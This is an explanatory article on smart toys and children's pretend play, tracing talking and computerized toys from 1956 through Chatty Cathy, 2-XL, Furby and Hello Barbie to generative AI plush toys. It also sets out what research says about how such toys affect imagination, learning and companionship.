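# Smart toys and children's play: seventy years of claims, from electronic toys to generative AI companions

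## What a smart toy is and what pretend play asks of a child

Smart toys use electronics to respond to a child, or seem to. Jason Yip, a researcher at the University of Washington, remarked in 2026 that children have always made their toys move and talk by imagining it, but now "the script has been flipped" and the toy comes with its own imitation of imagination. For decades, makers of talking toys, at first mechanical and later electronic, have promised that their products would teach children or keep them company, and critics have warned that such toys would do the imagining for the child. Both sides are predicting what happens to pretend play when the toy supplies the voice, character and story that the child used to supply.

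### Kinds of smart toy

The definition includes the words "or seem to" because a small child cannot easily tell a response from a coincidence. Many early talking toys spoke a random phrase whenever someone triggered them. The phrase would sometimes happen to fit, and a four-year-old might take it for an answer.

A conversational toy responds to a child's speech by speaking. The usual example is Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll from 2015. Its software recognized what the child said and picked a reply from more than 8,000 prerecorded lines, according to *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026). A generative toy is a conversational toy that uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, to compose each reply. Grem, Grok and Gabbo, plush characters from the California company Curio, are generative toys. According to *Toys that listen, talk, and play*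 (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), generative toys share open-ended spoken dialogue, memory of earlier sessions, and replies that fit the particular child.

When a toy composes its lines instead of choosing prewritten ones, human writers no longer fully determine its character. Hello Barbie's writers finished all of the doll's lines before a child heard them, so a parent could in principle have read the whole script, whereas nobody can read Gabbo's lines in advance. Xiao and colleagues, who let children design chatbot versions of their own toys, point out that even then the model may add traits the child never specified or drop traits the child expected to last. Dangol and colleagues note that generative toys also share the usual faults of chatbots, including wrong answers and unpredictable behavior.

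"Smart" here describes the toy, not the child. Advertisers often confuse this with the promise that a toy will make its owner cleverer. A robot dog that comes when a child whistles is a smart toy, though it may teach her nothing. A company may sell wooden blocks as good for spatial reasoning, but that doesn't make them smart toys. If a product is meant both to be smart and to make the child cleverer, its maker needs separate evidence for each claim.

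### What happens when a child pretends

In pretend play, a child treats an object, a person or a situation as something it is not. Middle-class American children start pretending around their first birthday and do it most at about four, according to Angeline Lillard's handbook chapter *The Development of Play*. In one study, most children of that age pretended for about 45 minutes out of three to four hours of observation. Children in every culture that researchers have studied pretend by the age of three. Amanda Hess's 2025 article *They're stuffed animals, they're also AI chatbots* reports that the language model in Curio's toys is meant to converse with children as young as three, so the toys can reach a child just before pretending peaks.

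Much of the theory of pretend play goes back to a lecture the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave in Leningrad in 1933, in which he used the example of a child riding a stick as a horse. The lecture survives because a stenographer took it down. Its newest English translation, *Play and its role in the mental development of the child* (Vygotsky, 2016), starts with how closely a very young child's words are tied to what she sees. A two-year-old asked to repeat "Tanya is walking" while Tanya sits in front of her will say that Tanya is sitting down. From about three, children begin to separate a word's meaning from the thing it names, but they cannot yet hold on to the meaning by itself. To think of an absent horse and act on the thought, a child needs another object to carry the meaning, which Vygotsky called a pivot. When the child rides the stick, he acts on the meaning "horse" and no longer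 on the look of the wood. Vygotsky wrote ordinary perception as a fraction with the object over its meaning, and play as the same fraction inverted.

Vygotsky rejected Goethe's view that for a child anything can be anything. An adult can put down a match and call it a horse, but a child cannot use a match or a postcard that way. A stick works, presumably because the child can straddle it. The child supplies almost everything else, including the gait, the neighing and the destination. Play researchers use the term "toy structure" for how far a toy's form and functions fix what it can stand for. A stick has little structure, a plastic horse has more, and a plastic horse that neighs and asks to be fed has a great deal. Vygotsky, who was not considering toys that talk, did not say when added structure stops helping a child pretend and starts to replace the child's own pretending.

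Psychologists call the use of a stick for a horse object substitution. Lillard lists two other transformations, both from the psychologist Alan Leslie. A child can give a thing a property it lacks, as when drinking from an empty cup, or act toward a thing that is not there. With dolls and stuffed animals, somebody also has to speak for the toy. Cassell and Ryokai's *Making Space for Voice*, a 2001 paper on technology for children's storytelling, describes how children come to do this. The youngest push the animal across the floor and make its noises. By four they give it lines, such as "What a lovely day. I think I'll go to the store." From around seven they can also step outside the character and narrate, telling a listener how the little dog pranced about as well as what it said. Cassell and Ryokai attach some weight to narration because a child who narrates has begun to think about what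 a listener needs to know, a skill also needed to write for an absent reader.

Keeping a story going also takes consistency. In the older translation of his lecture, Vygotsky (1933) observed that a girl who plays mother to her doll must obey the rules of motherly behavior for as long as the game lasts, even though nobody has set those rules for her. He thought early play was closer to memory than to imagination, and gave the example of a girl who cries when a doctor hurts her while looking at her throat, then pushes a spoon into her doll's mouth as soon as he leaves. This weakens the stronger claims that talking toys rob three-year-olds of their creativity, since much of what a three-year-old brings to a doll is a replay of her own day, though a toy company could not have scripted that day for her.

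Pretending is partly invisible, which complicates every study of it. In Lillard's example, a child who puts a spoon to a toy duck's mouth may be feeding the duck or only showing where spoons go. Observers therefore count outward signs. The coding scheme in *Maternal anxiety and depression and their associations with mother–child pretend play*, a longitudinal study, includes speaking in an obviously different voice, narrating a pretend action and mentioning things that are not there, such as juice in an empty cup. A play assessment from the UNC School of Medicine (2021) includes moving a doll as if it were alive, as a sign that the child is starting to see that she can take the doll's role. Signs like these are harder to interpret when the toy moves and talks by itself. A child who lets the toy speak has no reason to change her own voice, so an observer who counts voices will record less pretending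 even if the child has imagined an elaborate plot.

What a child loses when a toy takes over part of the pretending depends on whether pretending builds the mind or only shows what it can already do. Vygotsky held that children work their way toward abstract thought by separating meanings from things in play, where a child is "a head taller than himself." On this view, the toy would take away some of the practice that builds the mind. For the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, as Lillard reads him, a child who pretends shows that she has already separated meanings from things. She pretends because she cannot yet adapt to reality and so changes it to suit her wishes, and she grows out of it. The toy would then deprive her of some fun at most. Lillard concludes that the role of play in development is still not well understood.

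### The four contributions

Play with a toy character needs a voice, a personality, a story and a decision about what happens next. A child playing alone with an inert toy supplies all four.

Suppose a four-year-old boy has sat his teddy bear at the table. "I don't like soup," he growls in the bear's voice. He has made the bear fussy and rather rude, a character that nothing in its stitched face determines. He has also made up a story, perhaps drawing on last night's dinner, in which the bear must finish its soup before it can go on the boat. When the growling stops, the boy has to choose what happens next. The bear could give in or throw the spoon, but he decides that it is ill, and the table becomes a hospital. If he had decided nothing, the game would have ended there, because the bear can't continue it for him.

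A doll with a few recorded phrases takes over the voice and some of the character and leaves the rest to the child. A generative toy can take over all four, including proposing the next game. It can also disrupt pretend play that the child has already started. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026) describes a three-year-old who offered Gabbo an imaginary present. The toy replied that it could not open the present and changed the subject.

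Real play with a plain bear is less tidy than the soup example. In a transcript from the University of Pennsylvania, a girl named Debby is looking at picture books with her mother, who tells her to ask the bear if he wants to read. "Bear, you want look into book?" Debby says, and shows him the book. She then tells him to listen and points out a gingerbread house and a reindeer. The idea that the bear might like books comes at least as much from the mother as from Debby, and so does the opening move. Nobody speaks for the bear, and Debby carries on as though he had said yes. When an adult or another child is in the room, people share the work of pretending, so a talking toy may take over a part that the child was never doing.

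### What people claim, and compared with what

People make three kinds of claims about smart toys, and advertisements seldom separate them. Some claims are about learning, such as that the child will gain words, facts or skills. Others are about whether the toy will help or harm the child's imagination. The rest are about companionship, and people disagree over whether the child gains a friend or a poor copy of one. According to the University of Cambridge, companies widely market generative toys as "learning companions or friends", a phrase that combines the claims about learning and companionship.

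Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. A vocabulary test can show that a child learned words from a toy, but not whether she pretended with it. Some early-years practitioners in the Cambridge project expected that the toys might eventually help with language, while the researchers found the same sort of toy poor at pretend play. These views don't contradict each other. Companionship is the hardest to test. It is little evidence that a child hugs a talking toy and says she loves it, since children do the same with a plain bear.

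All of these claims also need a comparison, because a toy does good or harm only relative to what the child would otherwise have been doing. Curio compares its toys with screens; one of its advertisements urged parents to "ditch the tablet without losing the fun." A plush toy that answers may well be better for a child than an hour of television. Critics of smart toys tend to compare them with the same toy, silent. Hess, for example, decided after a stilted conversation with Grem that it was no upgrade to the teddy bear and wrote, "It's more like a replacement for me." She took out the voice box and left the silent plush in the playroom. The next morning her younger son made beeping noises at it, and her older son invented a game in which the brothers tickled each other's knees to win guardianship of it. This is slight evidence, since it concerns two boys on one morning, who had never played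 with the toy while it could talk and who ended up throwing it in the air and chanting for television.

Other critics worry that smart toys will replace time with people. Fairplay, an American advocacy group, argues that AI toys can displace play with other children and undermine relationships with caring adults. The physician Dana Suskind, in Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), fears that many families will use AI companions as a substitute for the human interaction that children need most. Both claims are partly about how children spend their time, and an hour with Gabbo might replace an hour with a friend or an hour of cartoons. It also matters which person the toy replaces. Cassell and Ryokai cite research in which children's fantasy play was more complex with other children than with parents, and a review that found no evidence that caregivers improve its quality. On that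 evidence, replacing a playmate with a toy would harm a child's pretend play more than replacing a parent would, though the child might miss the parent in other ways.

An experiment can isolate the effect of a toy's electronics by keeping everything else the same. Cassell and Ryokai built StoryMat, a quilt with houses and roads on it that recorded the stories children told there with a stuffed animal and played back stories by earlier visitors. They compared it with an identical quilt that did neither. The researchers randomly assigned 36 children aged five to eight to one quilt or the other, and the children played alone or in pairs after the adult had left the room. Differences in storytelling between the two groups can reasonably be attributed to the recording and playback rather than the quilt itself, but this kind of experiment can't show whether playing with StoryMat is better than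 playing with a grandmother.

Even a well-matched plain toy makes a poor comparison if the child has owned it for a year and the smart toy is new. Lillard reports a distinction between exploring an object, when the child asks "What does this object do?", and playing with it, when the child asks "What can I do with this object?" Children explore an object first and play with it once it is familiar. A toy with many functions presumably keeps a child exploring for longer, so a girl who spends twenty minutes finding out what Grem will answer may still pretend with it in the third week. Her excitement may equally be a novelty effect, which is interest that arises because a toy is new and fades with use. Researchers have to observe her again in the third week to find out.

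## What talking and computerized toys could do, 1956 to 2000

How long a toy can keep surprising a child depends partly on how many phrases or movements it stores and how it picks the next one. Except for a bear that only mumbled, the talking toys of 1956 to 2000 played prewritten lines. They differed in what triggered a line and whether the line related to what the child had just done.

### Electronic brains and a pull string

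In 1956, Time reported that toy buyers at American department stores were looking forward to an "electronic Christmas". Several of the season's toys had the word "brain" in their names. The Brain was an $11.95 car from the Jay V. Zimmerman Company of St. Louis, with an electronic circuit in the head of its robot driver. A child set the course in advance, and the car then turned, dodged and fired plastic missiles along the way. Time mentions no sensors, so the car presumably couldn't respond to obstacles in its path.

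The $5 Brainy Bug moved until its feelers touched something, such as a cat, then changed direction. Tricky Tommy, a battery-powered tractor from Louis Marx & Company, also turned when it hit an obstacle, and its driver appeared to shift gears at each collision. The gearshift was only for show, but it made the turn look like the driver's decision. Of the four contributions, these toys took over only the next move, and only the steering, so a child still had to decide where Tommy was going and why.

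Mattel's Chatty Cathy, a doll nearly twenty inches tall, supplied its own voice. Google Arts & Culture, an online museum collection, gives 1959 as the doll's first year. The catalog entry *"Chatty Cathy" Talking Doll, circa 1963*, from The Henry Ford museum in Michigan, gives 1960, which matches the copyright date on the doll's back. Both list eleven original phrases, and The Henry Ford adds that there were eighteen by 1963.

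A child made the doll talk by pulling a string, which, according to Make:'s *Good Vibrations*, wound up a metal spring and drew the needle's arm back to the start of a miniature record. The record had several grooves coiled around one another, each with its own phrase, where an ordinary record has one long groove. The needle dropped into whichever groove lay beneath it, so the record's position determined which phrase played. The doll responded only to the string. A child could have heard every phrase in an afternoon. If every phrase was equally likely, that would have taken about 33 pulls, on average, for a doll with eleven phrases and about 63 for one with eighteen.

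The recordings, in the voice of a cheerful little girl, also gave the doll some character but no story. When the doll said "I hurt myself," the child could decide how that had happened or ignore the remark and keep playing.

### 2-XL, a tape that seemed to answer

2-XL was a brown plastic robot that quizzed children. Unlike Chatty Cathy, it gave replies that fit what the child had just done, and it did so without a computer. Michael J. Freeman designed it in 1976, according to Google Arts & Culture, and the toy company Mego sold it from 1978 to 1981, according to Global Toy News' *Hello Human Friends* (2022). It ran on eight-track tapes, the cartridges then common in car stereos. A child listened to a question and pressed one of four buttons on the robot's stomach, and the robot told her whether she was right.

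Freeman described the method in a 1978 patent, *Real time conversational toy*. The tape has four parallel tracks, and in his preferred version the playback head reads one at a time. While the robot asks a question, all four tracks carry the same words, so the head can be on any of them. For the next few seconds, each track carries a different reply, written for one of the possible answers. The buttons work as levers, and pressing one pushes the head to the matching track, so the child hears only that reply. All four tracks then carry the same new question.

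The replies had to finish at the same time, so Freeman left blank tape after the shorter ones. Each button stayed down until the child pressed another, so if she wandered off in the middle of a quiz, the robot would have kept praising or correcting her according to the last button she had pressed.

A button marked "more" took extra planning. A child who pressed it heard a longer passage about the topic on one track and, without knowing it, missed a new question on the other tracks. That question had only two possible answers because only two tracks were free to hold replies. The long passage ended at the same moment as those replies, so every track was then ready for the next question.

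*Real-time interactive conversational toy* (Freeman, 1993), a patent filed the year before Tiger Electronics brought 2-XL back on cassette, describes a tape-based toy that seems to remember a child's earlier answers. In one example, the robot promises a joke to any child who gets three animal questions right in a row.

| | Track A | Track B | Track C | Track D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | Which animal makes no sound? | Same | Same | Same |
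| After the first press | Chicken is wrong. Use A or B next | Horse is wrong. Use A or B next | Giraffe is right. Use C or D next | Tiger is wrong. Use A or B next |
| After the second press | Wrong both times. Use A or B next | Wrong, then right. Use A or B next | Right, then wrong. Use A or B next | Right both times. Use C or D next |
| After the third press | Wrong, no joke | Right, but no joke | Wrong after two right answers, no joke | Three right answers, and the joke |

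Suppose a girl presses C for giraffe. The recording on track C congratulates her, asks whether it is true that penguins have wings but cannot fly, and tells her to answer with C or D. If she had pressed A for chicken, the recording on track A would have asked the same question and told her to use A or B. The instructions keep the children who have made no mistakes apart from everyone else. By the end, only a child with three right answers should be listening to track D, so Freeman put the joke there. A child who ignored the instructions and pressed D at the end would also have heard it.

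Freeman called this pseudo-memory "because nothing is actually being stored in memory." The number of tracks limits it. Three questions with four answers each can produce 64 sequences of answers, but four tracks can hold only four replies at once, so most sequences have to share a reply. The robot can therefore tell a child she did better on the second question, but it cannot remind her which animal she got wrong on the first.

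In the printed example, the statement about penguins is true, but the button for "true" mistakenly leads to the reply for a wrong answer. A robot playing that script would have told children who answered correctly that they were wrong and praised the others, because any judgment 2-XL showed was the scriptwriter's.

2-XL supplied the voice and the character of a joking schoolmaster and determined what happened next, leaving the child only to choose among the answers offered. A quiz has little story, though Freeman suggested that his tapes could also hold interactive stories.

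### Simon, Speak & Spell and Big Trak

By the end of the 1970s, computer chips had become cheap enough for toys. John Skow tried out many of these toys for his 1979 Time article, *Those Beeping, Thinking Toys*. One was Milton Bradley's Simon, a plate-shaped game that flashed a sequence of colored lights, with a musical note for each, and the player had to press the colors in the same order. The sequence grew by one color if she succeeded, and Simon blew a raspberry if she failed. The game stored the sequence so far, checked each press against it, and chose the next color at random. Because Simon determined every next move and had no character apart from the raspberry, it gave children very little to pretend about.

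Texas Instruments' Speak & Spell, released in 1978, would say "Spell wash," name each letter as the child pressed it, and then say whether the word was correct. After two wrong attempts it spelled the word aloud and moved on, and after ten words it gave a score. 2-XL's tape already recorded whether each button was right or wrong, but Speak & Spell compared the letters the child typed with a spelling in its memory, so it could judge attempts its designers had not foreseen. It had a small vocabulary of 200 commonly misspelled words, according to the Computer History Museum's *Speak & Spell*.

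Even 200 words were hard to fit into a toy. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* recounts that the engineers used two 128-kilobit memory chips when the state of the art was 16 kilobits, and still couldn't store recordings. They used linear predictive coding instead, which treats each point on a sound wave as a weighted sum of the points just before it. The toy had to store only the pitch, the loudness and the weights, which change slowly as the mouth changes shape. A synthesizer chip rebuilt the wave from these values, producing a pleasant male voice that could name any letter. According to Skow, children soon learned to make it spell out swear words.

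Milton Bradley's Big Trak, a six-wheeled tank, had the child supply the program instead. She pressed a series of buttons on its back, and the tank stored the commands and carried them out in order. Skow imagined an eight-year-old planning a complicated route under the dining room table to attack the cat. The tank chirped as it set off, played a tune at the end, and yipped five times if its owner walked away and left it on. The Brain had also followed a preset course in 1956, but Big Trak's 24 buttons let a child plan a more elaborate one. She made up the story and chose the moves, though she had to choose them all before the tank started.

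Parker Brothers' Rom, a spaceman doll from the same season, breathed heavily, buzzed, and sounded one gong for good and two for evil. It could not move its arms or legs, and Skow expected it to end up under the sofa. But the child still had to decide who was evil and what the spaceman would do about it, so Rom left much more to the child than Simon did.

### Three bears

Two electronic bears competed for American shoppers at Christmas 1985. The cheaper, at about $30, was A. G. Bear, made by Axlon, the new company of Atari founder Nolan Bushnell. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of the two bears*, a chip in the bear picked up a child's voice and imitated it at such low fidelity that it came out as a mumble. The bear stored no lines, and the length and tune of its mumble came from whatever the child had just said.

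A. G. Bear left most of the pretending to the child. It answered at the right moment and sounded like a bear, but in practice the child had to decide what it meant. Paul Valentine, a toy industry analyst, told the newspaper that children had been talking to their teddies for decades without any technology, and he thought that turning this fantasy into reality hadn't worked.

Teddy Ruxpin, from the new company Worlds of Wonder, sold for $60 to $90 and told stories in clear English while its eyes and mouth moved. A cassette player in the bear's back played the stories. Science History Institute's *Teddy Ruxpin Mechanical Animal* (2021) explains that stereo cassettes usually have one track for each ear, but on Teddy's cassettes the right track held the sound and the left held data that drove the motors in the face. The Strong, a museum of play in Rochester, New York, also describes two tracks.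 The Christian Science Monitor wrote of a "four-track tape," perhaps because a stereo cassette has two tracks on each side.

The left track made the bear seem to talk, but it did not let the bear respond to what a child said or did. In shops, a display started Teddy talking when someone came within ten feet, but at home the bear could not detect anyone. It read to the end of the tape whether the child was following in the storybook or had fallen asleep. While the tape ran, it determined Teddy Ruxpin's voice, character, story and next move. Afterward, a child could make up her own adventures for the bear, as with any stuffed animal. The player also worked with ordinary cassettes, and The Strong's archivist recalls that the bear could play your mother's Phil Collins tape.

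The inventor Ralph Baer licensed Smarty Bear to Lewis Galoob Toys in 1986. The bear laughed when a child tickled it, protested when she turned it upside down, fell asleep when she ignored it, and answered questions. Baer's papers at The Strong include the scripts for its phrases, so the answers were prewritten, but it is less clear how the bear distinguished between questions. An accessory called the Smarty Box played specially coded videotapes, and the bear talked with the cartoon characters on the screen and helped its nephew Argyle out of trouble. During those conversations, the bear responded to signals on the tape while the child watched.

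### Julie's ten words

Many dolls with computers in them were on sale in 1987. The most ambitious was Worlds of Wonder's Julie, which cost up to $125 and was meant to recognize speech. Speech Technology's *Toys That Have a Voice* describes a much simpler forerunner, Radio Rex, a toy dog that was supposed to leap out of its kennel when someone called its name. An electromagnet held back a spring until a sound with energy around 500 hertz, such as the vowel in "Rex," released it. Presumably any word with the same vowel would have worked too, but the toy often failed to respond to anything people shouted.

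Julie had to tell one word from another, which takes far more computing. The doll used a Texas Instruments signal processor that could multiply two numbers in 200 nanoseconds, a speed that thrilled engineers at the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *TMS32010 Digital Signal Processor*. Nancy Gibbs reported in another Time article, *You Call These Toys?*, that the owner first had to teach the doll ten "secret words" in her own voice. This kind of recognizer stores each word's sound pattern and later looks for the closest match in what it hears. If it detects "hungry," the doll can play a line about food without following the whole sentence.

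The advertised abilities were greater. *Julie is coming!* (1987), an enthusiastic item in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said the doll could answer more than 100 questions and had several replies to the one about being hungry. Ten words aren't enough to distinguish 100 questions unless the doll also uses what it has just said to interpret them, so that "yes" means one thing after a question about food and another after a question about songs. Julie may have worked this way, or the number may have been a marketing exaggeration.

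In October 1987 an officer of Worlds of Wonder demonstrated the Julie doll at the company's annual meeting, apparently forgetting that it needed to learn the ten words in his voice. When he asked, "Julie, are you hungry?", the doll replied, "Can we talk about your friends?" Gibbs noted that the audience was not impressed.

The answer was wrong but well chosen, whether by luck or design. A doll that has not understood a child can ask a question that would suit almost any conversation, and a five-year-old might have started talking about her friends. Nearly forty years later, Gabbo also changed the subject when a child offered it an imaginary present. According to The Press, Julie also had a blunter response when it did not understand, which was to tell the child not to mumble.

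Julie also had sensors for light, temperature and movement, and might ask for a sweater if its owner took it outside. This was impressive in a doll, but it could disrupt pretend play. If a child carried Julie into the garden in January and announced that they were at the beach, the doll could have interrupted with a request for warmer clothes, because its sensors measured the real temperature. Julie took over the voice, the character and many of the next moves in the game, and its moves could conflict with the child's story.

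Other dolls sold that Christmas took over different parts of pretend play. Playmates' Jill, a doll meant to be twelve years old, told a story about a haunted house and asked whether to go in by the front door, the back door or a window. The child's answer determined what happened next. This let the child share in the story more than Teddy Ruxpin did, but only by choosing among three scripted options. Coleco's talking Cabbage Patch Kids detected one another by radio, and when two came within 25 feet, one would call out that it had found its cousin.

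Mattel's Baby Heather could turn its head toward whoever was speaking, and an internal clock controlled when it acted hungry or sleepy. Gibbs warned that if a parent set the clock wrong, Heather might wake the household at four in the morning by acting hungry.

### Toys that needed looking after

Bandai's Tamagotchi, which went on sale in Japan in 1996, was built around such demands. It was a plastic egg on a chain, with three buttons and a small screen showing a creature made of a few dots. It sensed only button presses, and it kept track of the creature's age, hunger and happiness. The creature grew hungrier and less happy over time. The toy had no voice, but it beeped when the creature needed attention. A child fed the creature, played with it and cleaned up after it, and it died if she neglected it for too long. The Tamagotchi controlled what a child did next more than any talking doll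 had, because its beeps could interrupt dinner or class.

Furby, which Tiger Electronics introduced in 1998, was a furry, talking creature with needs of this kind. Its patent application, *Interactive Toy* (1999), lists switches in Furby's belly, back and tongue, a light sensor between its eyes, a metal ball that rolled when someone tipped the toy over, and an infrared link to other Furbys. The toy also had a microphone, but its circuit detected only sudden sharp noises such as a clap.

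Tiger's engineers used those few inputs cleverly. In one game, the child covered and uncovered Furby's eyes twice and rubbed its back, and Furby announced that it was ready. The child then asked a question and rubbed its back again, and Furby answered. The second rub triggered the answer, and Furby did not process the question. The toy's source code, *Interactive Toy* (Hampton and Schulz, 1998), lists a "fortune teller mode," which is probably the same game.

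The code also shows how Furby picked its remarks. Each sensor had sixteen possible responses. For a tickle on the belly, the program drew eight at random and played the other eight in a fixed order, restarting the sequence if nothing touched the toy for about twelve seconds. A child who kept tickling could therefore hear one reaction build on another, but could not predict what she would get when she came back later. After about thirty seconds with no activity, Furby picked a line from its boredom table.

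Furby's hunger was stored as a number that started at 255 and fell by one, or sometimes two, whenever something set off a sensor. Playing with Furby therefore made it hungrier, unlike a Tamagotchi, which grew hungry with time. Below 128, Furby began to complain, and each press on its tongue added 32. A child couldn't see the number and heard only that her pet wanted food. If she didn't feed it, Furby acted sick and lost interest in everything else, and she then had to feed it ten or fifteen times before it began to recover.

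Furby was best known for seeming to learn English. A new one spoke Furbish, an invented language in which "kah a-tay" meant "I'm hungry," and over days of play it used more and more English. The English was already in its memory and the program brought it out in stages, so Furby would have done this even in a home where nobody spoke English. *Interactive Toy* describes four ages, which the toy kept in a memory that survived a change of batteries. The older the Furby, the more it used the language Tiger had programmed into it, which could be English, Spanish, Italian, French, German or Japanese.

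Julian Edgar (2000), in *What's Inside A Furby?*, took a Furby apart for an Australian electronics magazine and came to the same conclusion. He thought the toy replaced each Furbish phrase with its English equivalent after speaking it a set number of times. The patent application attributes the change more loosely to how much the child played. Hampton and Schulz programmed even the oldest Furby to go back to its infant vocabulary now and then. A note in the code puts this at a quarter of the time, but the number used in the program works out at nearer a fifth.

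The illusion was good enough that the US National Security Agency banned Furbys from its offices, fearing they could record and repeat conversations. "Furby has absolutely no ability to do any recording whatsoever," said Roger Shiffman of Tiger Electronics in CBS News' *Talking Toy Or Spy?*. In a January 1999 press release, which Snopes quotes from a later article, he also said that each Furby was "preprogrammed to react to its environment."

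A Furby could, however, learn habits. If a child tickled its belly, heard a kissing sound and then patted its back twice, the toy became more likely to make that sound at the next tickle. After enough repetitions it did so nearly every time, though the habit could fade if she stopped patting. She could also train a different response in its place. This was learning in a modest sense, since two Furbys with different owners would come to behave differently. But the child was choosing among sounds the toy already had, and she could not teach it a new word by patting it.

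Counts of Furby's vocabulary vary. The Computer History Museum's *Furby* gives 42 words of Furbish, and Edgar found 44 entries in the dictionary that came with the toy. He put the spoken vocabulary at 160 words, which the program could combine into about 1,000 phrases. Time later counted nearly 200 words in Furbish and English together. The figures would roughly agree if Edgar's 160 excluded the Furbish words.

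Furbys could also communicate with each other by infrared. They had sixteen signals, which could make another Furby start dancing or act as if it had caught a cold. When Edgar borrowed a second Furby to test this, his own did not communicate with it, though hobbyists had used television remote controls to interfere with theirs.

Furby supplied the voice and much of the character that a child would otherwise have made up, and it often suggested what to do next by asking for food or a game. But it had almost no story. It never explained where it came from or what it had done that day, so a child could pretend her Furby was a lost prince, and only its behavior, such as burping, would conflict with the story.

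Sony's AIBO, a robot dog that went on sale in 1999 for about $2,500, sensed far more of the room. It had a camera, microphones, a distance sensor and a touch sensor on its head, and it could find a brightly colored ball and walk over to kick it. Its actions depended on what it detected and on simulated drives and moods, and its behavior changed from a clumsy puppy's to an adult's over weeks of use. A pat on the head made the action it had just performed more likely, much as two pats on the back did for Furby. The first AIBO expressed itself through musical tones, colored lights and gestures rather than speech, so a child who wanted the dog to say something had to supply the words herself. Psychologists soon began to study what children thought it was.

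## From Hello Barbie's recorded lines to toys that generate speech

Furby and the first AIBO did all their computing on board, which limited how much of a child's speech they could understand. Hello Barbie, which Mattel released in November 2015, sent the child's voice over the internet to larger computers and played a recorded line in response. Generative toys work the same way, except that the remote computers compose the reply.

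### A button, a server and 8,000 lines

A child talked to Hello Barbie by holding down its belt buckle, and the microphone hidden in the doll's necklace worked only while the buckle was pressed. According to Mattel's *Hello Barbie Instruction Manual* (2015), the child had to wait for a tone before speaking and release the buckle to hear the reply. Mattel recommended holding the doll within about a foot and playing somewhere quiet.

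The recording traveled by Wi-Fi to the servers of ToyTalk, the San Francisco company that built the software. Martin Reddy, its chief technical officer, described the next steps to Communications of the ACM. The software began transcribing the words as soon as the child started to speak, and it revised the transcript as more sound arrived. When she released the button, it chose the most likely version, matched that against a library of words and phrases, and picked a reply. The doll could answer about half a second after she finished because the software had already processed most of her speech.

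In *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child*, Vlahos (2015) described how the doll's writers listed the words that the software should detect in a child's answer to each question Barbie might ask. After "Hey, how are you?", words such as "good" and "fantastic" led to "Great! Me, too," while "bad" led to "I'm sorry to hear that." The reply could lead to another question with its own list, so every conversation followed a path through a branching script, and some paths ran to 200 exchanges. The writers prepared for nearly 200 answers to a question about favorite music, including the band My Bloody Valentine ("They are so emo").

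If the software didn't recognize the child's words, or the child said something nobody had foreseen, the doll used an all-purpose line such as "Really? No way!" Fortune (2015) also reported that when a girl talked nonsense, Barbie would bring up an interest the girl had mentioned in an earlier conversation.

This memory also depended on the writers, who marked certain questions with a "flag" so that the system would save the child's answers for days or weeks. In an interview with DW, ToyTalk cofounder Oren Jacob compared it to a mobile game that remembers where the player left off. Kellogg Insight's *The Dolls Have Ears—and Algorithms* reports that the doll stopped asking about siblings once a girl had said she was an only child. An actress recorded lines such as "Oh, you told me you liked your science class" in advance, so Barbie could mention only the kinds of facts the writers had planned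 for. Parents could check those plans by reading more than 260 pages of the dialogue, according to TechRepublic's *Wi-Fi-enabled ‘Hello Barbie’ records conversations with kids*.

At times the script supplied all four contributions. In Mattel's playtests, girls aged six to eight helped Barbie solve a mystery about zoo animals and missing bananas, and rode imaginary horses into a forest. The writers had invented the mystery and the forest, and a girl's answers could change the story only in ways the writers had allowed for. When Barbie mentioned some orange fur as a clue, one girl looked for it in the room, couldn't find it, and walked away saying, "It's freaking me out." A playmate could have told her that the fur was pretend, but the doll could not detect that she was searching for it.

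Vlahos also watched Barbie ask a seven-year-old named Tiara about the last nice thing her sister had done. Tiara said her sister had helped with a project "and then she destroyed it." Barbie answered, "Oh, yeah, tell me more!" and then asked whether Tiara had told her sister how cool she was. The software could select its next line without detecting that Tiara was upset.

That doll was still unfinished, but the version sold in shops also got stuck. In 2016, McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues observed nine children aged six to ten with Hello Barbie (*Toys that Listen*, 2017). All of them noticed when a toy was repeating itself, and many grew frustrated when Barbie did not change the subject or respond to their questions. During one session, a parent revoked permission for the doll's use through its online account, and Barbie stopped working within a minute.

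### CogniToys Dino

The same nine children played with CogniToys Dino, a plastic dinosaur that used IBM's question-answering system, Watson. Its maker, the startup Elemental Path (2015), announced it the February before Hello Barbie went on sale and sought $50,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.

Hello Barbie opened with questions of its own, whereas the Dino usually began by asking whether the child wanted a game, a story or an answer to a question. The Dino would try to answer almost anything. It said "Only if you throw me" when a six-year-old asked whether it could fly.

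The Dino drew its answers from a library that didn't cover every question. Donald Coolidge, a cofounder of Elemental Path, told Communications of the ACM about a child who wanted to know why a goat is a goat and a chicken is a chicken. To such a question, the Dino might reply, "Hmmm, that's a good question. Why don't you ask me that later?" The system flagged the question, and if enough children asked it, the staff wrote an answer, so the toy's range could grow after a family had bought it.

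McReynolds and colleagues found that the children were most engaged when they asked their own questions, which suited the Dino. The Dino also got caught in loops less often than Barbie. The children still recognized its stock excuses, and a nine-year-old girl later began using them on her father when she did not want to do what he asked. Digital Trends' *CogniToys Dino Toy review* reported that the reviewer's seven-year-old son took to the toy at once and bonded with it over Batman and ice cream, but also listed occasional misunderstandings among its faults.

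The Dino waited for questions, so the child decided what happened next more often than with Barbie. But a child who asks the Dino why the sky is blue isn't necessarily pretending.

### How a generative toy composes a reply

Curio has published an account of how Gabbo and its other plush toys work. A child shakes the toy or presses its power button, and it then keeps listening without another press. When she stops talking, the toy sends the recording over Wi-Fi to Curio's servers, where software turns the speech into text. A language model writes a reply, and the toy plays it in an artificial voice. The conversation continues until someone says "shut off," holds down the power button, or leaves the toy alone for ten minutes.

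A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. To make it write as Gabbo, the maker's software gives it standing instructions, known as a character prompt, followed by the recent parts of the conversation and the child's latest remark. The instructions might describe a cheerful creature who speaks to small children in short sentences. The model then writes what such a character would plausibly say next, and the software repeats the process at the child's next turn.

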